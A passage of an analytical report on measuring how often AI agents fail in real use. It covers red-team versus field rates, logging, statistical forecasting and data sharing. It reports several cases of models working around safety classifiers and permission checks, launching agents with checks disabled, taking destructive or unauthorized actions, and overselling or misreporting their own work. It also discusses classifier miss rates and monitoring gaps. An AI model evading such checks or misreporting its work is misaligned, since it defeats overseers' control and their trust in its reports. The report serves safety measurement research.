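Mythos 5.1 also bypassed restrictions in real use, despite a 0% failure rate in the sandbox tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. In all these cases it was trying to complete the user's task. These failures are not identical to sandbox escapes, but they show that the 0% test result did not mean the model would always respect its restrictions.

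### Rates from monitored internal use

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 used these workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls. If Anthropic's internal sessions are similar and each tool call takes one completion, workarounds could occur in up to 1.1% of sessions at a rate of 0.01% per completion.

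That is close to Transluce's 1.9%, although the published percentages differ by a factor of at least 190. The true figure for Anthropic could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and one bad session may contain several workarounds.

The system card for Opus 5 also reports a rate below 0.01% for attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic calls this rate comparable to Mythos 5's. In the simulated hacking exercise, however, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions 2.6 times as often as Opus 5. That gap apparently didn't carry over to this measure of real use, perhaps because employees rarely give the models impossible hacking tasks.

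Different tests of the same model can also give very different failure rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists a failure rate of 0.8% in a test of destructive actions on production systems. When Anthropic restarted real sessions from just before an earlier model had done something destructive, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18% to 25% of the time. A developer converting a red-team failure rate would first have to choose between these results, which differ by a factor of more than 20.

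### Harm among flagged sessions

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives another set of rates from real use. Anthropic had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions instead.

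Both figures are percentages of flagged sessions, so neither measures how common such harm is overall. If the safety systems flag 1% of manually approved sessions, the 6.3% corresponds to 630 harmful sessions per million, plus any that were not flagged.

Even the comparison between the two modes could mislead. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they flag 381 manually approved sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the share of flagged sessions that involve serious harm is 6.3% (24/381) for manual approval and 2.4% (24/1,000) for auto mode. These match the published percentages, even though both modes are equally safe in this example.

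Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the auto-mode classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

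The classifier missed 17% of real overstepping actions, which suggests that it does worse on real traffic, perhaps because a well-meant mistake looks less suspicious than an attack. But the sample had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the classifier may have improved between the tests.

### Incident reports without denominators

Lists of incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. Anthropic, for example, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

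Public incident collections also don't show how often agents fail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents, including 67 with coding agents and 17 with browser agents. Coding agents may be more dangerous, or people may use them more and report their failures more often.

The number of incidents also depends on what a collection counts as one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) combines reports of the same event into one record and gives a whole attack campaign a single record, however many pieces of malicious software it used. A record may therefore represent one affected user or thousands.

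These collections are more useful for checking whether red teams test for the right failures. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, mostly prompt injections, and 72 caused harm in real use. Most of that harm came from the agents' own decisions. Across the whole collection, an agent went beyond its task in 27 incidents and acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong file path or recipient, in 25. A red team that tested only prompt injection would miss these failures. But victims may never notice a successful attack, so the reported incidents could understate the harm from attackers.

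### Has anyone measured the same behavior in both settings?

None of these field rates seems to have a published red-team counterpart with the same definition, unit and grader, so agents still lack the paired rates that exist for chat models. OpenAI's replays of coding sessions come close, because the company can apply the same grader to simulated and real use, but they start from ordinary sessions instead of adversarial tests.

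Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 cover roughly similar behavior, but the replication counts severely harmful actions per run, while internal monitoring counts workarounds per completion.

Transluce has published its full rubrics, so researchers could use them to grade red-team transcripts. A red team could give an agent coding tasks in which a required check fails and count how often the agent evades the check. To compare that rate with SWE-chat, researchers would have to count only the real sessions in which a required check failed.

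Matching the definitions would be very important, because studies of real use already report different rates for similar failures. Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues studied a larger set that includes SWE-chat sessions and found about 3,600 cases in which an agent misreported its own work. Those cases occurred in at most 18% of sessions. They counted a failure only if the developer objected to it, while Transluce also counted false claims that the user never challenged.

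## What usage data would an AI developer need?

To forecast how often an agent will fail, a developer has to know how often each kind of situation arises and how often the agent fails in it. Agent logs can supply both, but only if the developer decides in advance what to record. Pan and colleagues know of no repository that records both agents' failures and how much people used the agents, and they argue that reliability researchers lack field data more than they lack methods.

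### A log entry for one session

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The project requires a colleague to approve every change, but none is available, so the agent merges its own fix. A minimal log entry for this session could look like this.

| Record | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Date and versions | 3 November; model 4.2, system prompt 31, action filter 7 | The system that the estimate describes |
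| Task type | Repair a failing build | Share of use |
| Tools and permissions | Command line, can merge code, can't deploy it | The failures that are possible |
| Autonomy | Actions approved automatically, user away for 38 minutes | Share of use without supervision |
| Amount of use | 1 session, 12 turns, 110 tool calls | The number to divide failures by |
| Triggering conditions | Required approval unavailable | Exposure to the situation a red team would test |
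| Outcome | Merged without approval | The number of failures |
| Severity and recovery | Serious; user reversed it after 20 minutes | The harm per failure |
| Sampling and grouping | Kept with probability 1; coded user and project | Importance weights, and failures that cluster |

The triggering conditions are the easiest usage data to get wrong. The developer has to record them in every session where they occur, including sessions where the agent waited for approval. If the log notes a missing approval only after something goes wrong, the developer can count the failures but not the opportunities to fail.

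Software can record some conditions automatically, such as a denied permission or a failed tool call. Finding others, such as an impossible task, unclear authorization or conflicting instructions, requires reading the session. A model can do this if it has a fixed list of conditions to choose from that includes "none of these". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small.

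The task types should also predict failure, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend. Counting marketing and finance sessions separately helps little if the agent's failures depend on whether it can delete files.

Self-driving car tests show why the log should include the amount of use as well as the number of failures. Pan and colleagues analyzed reports of disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, from tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much farther that their rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

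Estimating the severity of failures takes more data than estimating their frequency, because a few failures can cause most of the harm. Suppose 99 of every 100 unauthorized actions cost $10 to undo and the other costs $100,000. The average cost is about $1,010, but a log with 50 such actions has a 39% chance of containing an expensive one. If it contains none, the developer will estimate the average at $10.

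### From the log to a forecast

Suppose a developer has logged 200,000 sessions with its current agent and wants to forecast how often the next version will bypass a restriction. It sorts each session into exactly one category. It then runs the new version on test sessions rebuilt from the logs, with 300 for each of three triggering conditions and 30,000 ordinary sessions.

| Situation | Sessions in log | Share of use | Failures in tests | Forecast per million sessions | Range |
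|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission missing | 1,200 | 0.60% | 6 of 300 | 120 | 52 to 273 |
| Task impossible as stated | 400 | 0.20% | 30 of 300 | 200 | 129 to 307 |
| Hostile content | 20 | 0.01% | 15 of 300 | 5 | 2 to 12 |
| None of these | 198,380 | 99.19% | 0 of 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 99 |
| **Total** | 200,000 | 100% | | **325** | **183 to 691** |

Each forecast is the share of use multiplied by the test failure rate. The low end of each range is the product of the lower limits of the two Wilson intervals, and the high end is the product of their upper limits.

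The range for "none of these" uses the 3/n bound. The range for the total runs from the sum of the lower ends to the sum of the upper ends, so it is wider than a 95% interval.

Impossible tasks make up one session in 500 but account for more than half of the forecast failures. The developer can use the 10% red-team failure rate for these tasks once it knows their share of use from the log.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tests. For missing permissions, the upper limit on the test failure rate is almost five times the lower limit, while the two limits on the share of use differ by 12%. This developer would therefore gain more from further test runs than from further logs. The forecast also assumes that the rebuilt sessions are a fair sample of their category and that the grader makes no errors. The row for hostile content is the most likely to go out of date, because attackers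 can change their methods at any time.

The shares are less certain if situations come in bursts, for example because one large customer's system breaks. Pan and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the counts vary around the values their model predicts:

φ = Σ[(actual count − predicted count)² / predicted count] / degrees of freedom

If events occur independently at the predicted rate, φ is about 1. If φ is larger, the standard error is multiplied by √φ. For the self-driving cars, φ was as high as 3. A φ of 3 would widen the range for the share of impossible tasks from 0.18%–0.22% to 0.17%–0.23%.

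The correction can change a conclusion. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The correction raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the data no longer showed a clear improvement.

### How many sessions are enough

If a developer estimates a situation's share of use from k observed cases, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so 100 cases give an error of about 10%. Collecting 100 cases takes about 100,000 sessions if the situation arises once in 1,000 sessions, and about 10 million if it arises once in 100,000.

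Comparing versions also takes a lot of data. If an update raises a failure rate from 5 to 10 per 100,000 sessions, the developer needs about 470,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

Searching for unknown kinds of failure needs a different calculation. Williams and colleagues ruled out new kinds of misaligned behavior above roughly 0.003% in GPT-5.4, a chat model, by assuming that their audit of about 700,000 items would catch any kind that appeared ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and they wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any common enough to matter. That allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one:

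chance of fewer than 10 cases ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.5%

For rare events, this chance depends only on the expected number of cases, which is the sample size N multiplied by the failure rate θ. It falls to 0.5% when the expected number is 20:

N · θ = 20

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

The next table shows how the necessary sample depends on the quality of the audit, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Failure rate to rule out | Audit needs 1 case | Audit needs 10 cases | Audit needs 50 cases |
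|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,300 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 530,000 | 2 million | 7 million |
| 1 in a million | 5.3 million | 20 million | 70 million |

If OpenAI needed 50 cases to notice a pattern in its audit, the 700,000 items would rule out only failures that occur in more than 0.01% of items. Agent samples are usually smaller. Under the original assumptions, the 120,000 internal coding sessions that OpenAI replayed could rule out only new kinds of failure that occur in more than about one in 6,000 sessions. A developer may also need more cases to notice a pattern in an agent's work, because it has to find each failure among hundreds of tool calls.

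### How quickly the data go out of date

Using more data usually means including older data, and failure rates can change while a model stays in service. The failure rates of OpenAI's chat models typically varied more within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. But the categories that changed most varied more between deployments, so the biggest changes came with new models.

Some of the variation within deployments may be due to chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over just over seven weeks. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have appeared about three times a week, and counts that small fluctuate a lot.

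Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal changes. They now suspect the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

Agent use can change quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

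Wider use of automatic approval can raise the deployment failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1% of supervised sessions and 0.5% of sessions with automatic approval. If the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.18% to 0.26%.

A developer can use recent data for common situations, but often not for rare ones. With 50,000 sessions a week, a situation that arises once in 500 sessions will occur about 100 times a week. One that arises once in 50,000 sessions would take almost two years to occur 100 times, and by then the early data would describe a different product. For rare situations, the developer may have to accept a wider range for its estimate, or include older data and allow for what has changed since.

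### Traffic missing from the logs

Even a large sample doesn't measure the failure rate in kinds of use it leaves out. Williams and colleagues' main study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, enterprise customers, Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could easily have a different failure rate. If the logs cover 70% of use and failures are five times as common in the rest, the overall failure rate is 2.2 times the rate in the logs.

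A developer that can see API traffic may still be unable to count sessions. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it analyzes individual tool calls. A customer may also have people reviewing the agent's work in a system Anthropic can't see.

A developer can also overlook a channel that it runs itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

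Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could examine the channel afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human turn and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms.

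Monitoring of internal agents has had gaps too. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. A developer that publishes a rate should therefore also state what it covers. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about its review of 141,006 test runs, including which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered.

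### Analyzing conversations without reading them

Developers can study private conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic does this with Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open questions into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each cluster. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts, and the tool drops any cluster with too few users or conversations.

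This protects privacy well, as far as anyone has tested it. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results of three studies. They identified no users, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Dropping small clusters also removes rare failures that a risk estimate should include. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic talk that gives a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from different users, that minimum would hide anything that occurs in less than 0.4% of them. A failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear about 12 times and be dropped. After the Imperial College test, Anthropic said it planned to raise its minimums substantially.

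The clusters are also a poor measure of how common a failure is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the cluster descriptions tend to emphasize the most worrying conversations. For example, a correct answer without caveats may end up under "overconfidence". Anthropic has tested how accurately the tool identifies conversation topics, but not how accurately it judges model behavior. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, and open clusters for understanding what each category contains.

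Errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. In one study, Anthropic removed all results for one question because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading clusters. To use such counts in a forecast, a developer would need to measure the grader's errors on some conversations that people may read, such as those of consenting users.

### What outsiders can use instead

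Researchers outside AI companies can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations that volunteers shared between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series chat models. The resulting forecasts of production failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

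The WildChat results are surprisingly good for such old conversations, many of which are very short, but they are less useful for choosing between models. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. A model's reasoning helps a grader judge dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

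For six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools, they report forecast errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. These are six of the eight kinds of misaligned behavior, so the figure is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6. The two figures probably use different averages. The production rates came from ChatGPT, not from coding agents, so nobody has shown that WildChat can forecast agents' failure rates.

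Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published results from the adversarial testing tool Petri, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. An adversarial test can therefore rank models much as ordinary conversations do, even though it can't give their failure rates in ordinary use. The agreement may mostly reflect general quality, since a model that handles instructions and uncertainty badly will do poorly on both.

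Outsiders can also ask users for their data. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US digital rights group CDT, proposes that companies let users download their chat histories and donate them to researchers. Donors may differ from other users, as the developers who published their coding sessions in SWE-chat probably did. But donated agent sessions would include tool calls, which WildChat lacks.

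A third option is to work with the developer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR studied Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time agents save. None of the three groups aimed to measure how often agents fail, but the same method could count common failures. The samples excluded team, enterprise and API customers. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. As a result, some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

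Reviewers with confidential access can check a developer's argument without publishing the data behind it. Anthropic gave METR non-public material on whether its models could dangerously automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

### What developers publish about agents

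Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has some of the data a forecast needs. Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from the public API. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

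These are shares of tool calls, so long tasks count more than short ones. If irreversible calls were spread evenly over sessions of 110 calls, 59% of sessions would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few customer-service products, the share of sessions could be far lower. Anthropic can't tell which is true without linking calls into sessions. It also believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests.

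One result in the study comes close to a count of triggering conditions. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access and 13% of the time to clarify a vague request. These percentages cover only cases where the agent stopped and asked. To make a forecast, a developer also needs data on the cases where the agent lacked access and carried on.

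Three Anthropic publications provide even less data to calculate with. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that employees use Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but gives no counts of this use. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, which can't be turned into a rate without the number of active accounts. *Threat intelligence report* (2026) presents selected cases of misuse.

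Reporting laws don't supply the missing data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic reports on content moderation for the parts of Claude.ai that the act covers, not on how often agents fail at their work. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to report serious incidents to authorities. As with public incident collections, a regulator couldn't estimate a failure rate from these reports without also knowing how much people used the agents.

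### Whether to share more

Anthropic argues that a few companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that outsiders should be able to use it to answer their own questions. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check public datasets against their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public datasets. Outside researchers could also compare data across companies, which a single developer can't do because it sees only its own traffic.

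The main objection to sharing usage data is privacy, which is a greater concern for agent sessions than for chats because sessions can contain a company's code, passwords and customer records. Sharing can also help attackers. In the pilot, Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, although these and other redactions affected less than 5% of conversations in each study. The company found the program slow and expensive to run, partly because staff reviewed every cluster before releasing it.

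These objections are much weaker for counts than for transcripts. A developer could publish the number of sessions in each broad situation, the number of failures and the versions involved, as in the worked forecast above. The row for hostile content had only 20 sessions, so a minimum of 1,000 users would remove it. But Anthropic considers the discovery of a suppressed count a privacy harm only if the count exposes a person or organization. By that standard, a developer could publish small counts for categories as broad as "task impossible as stated".
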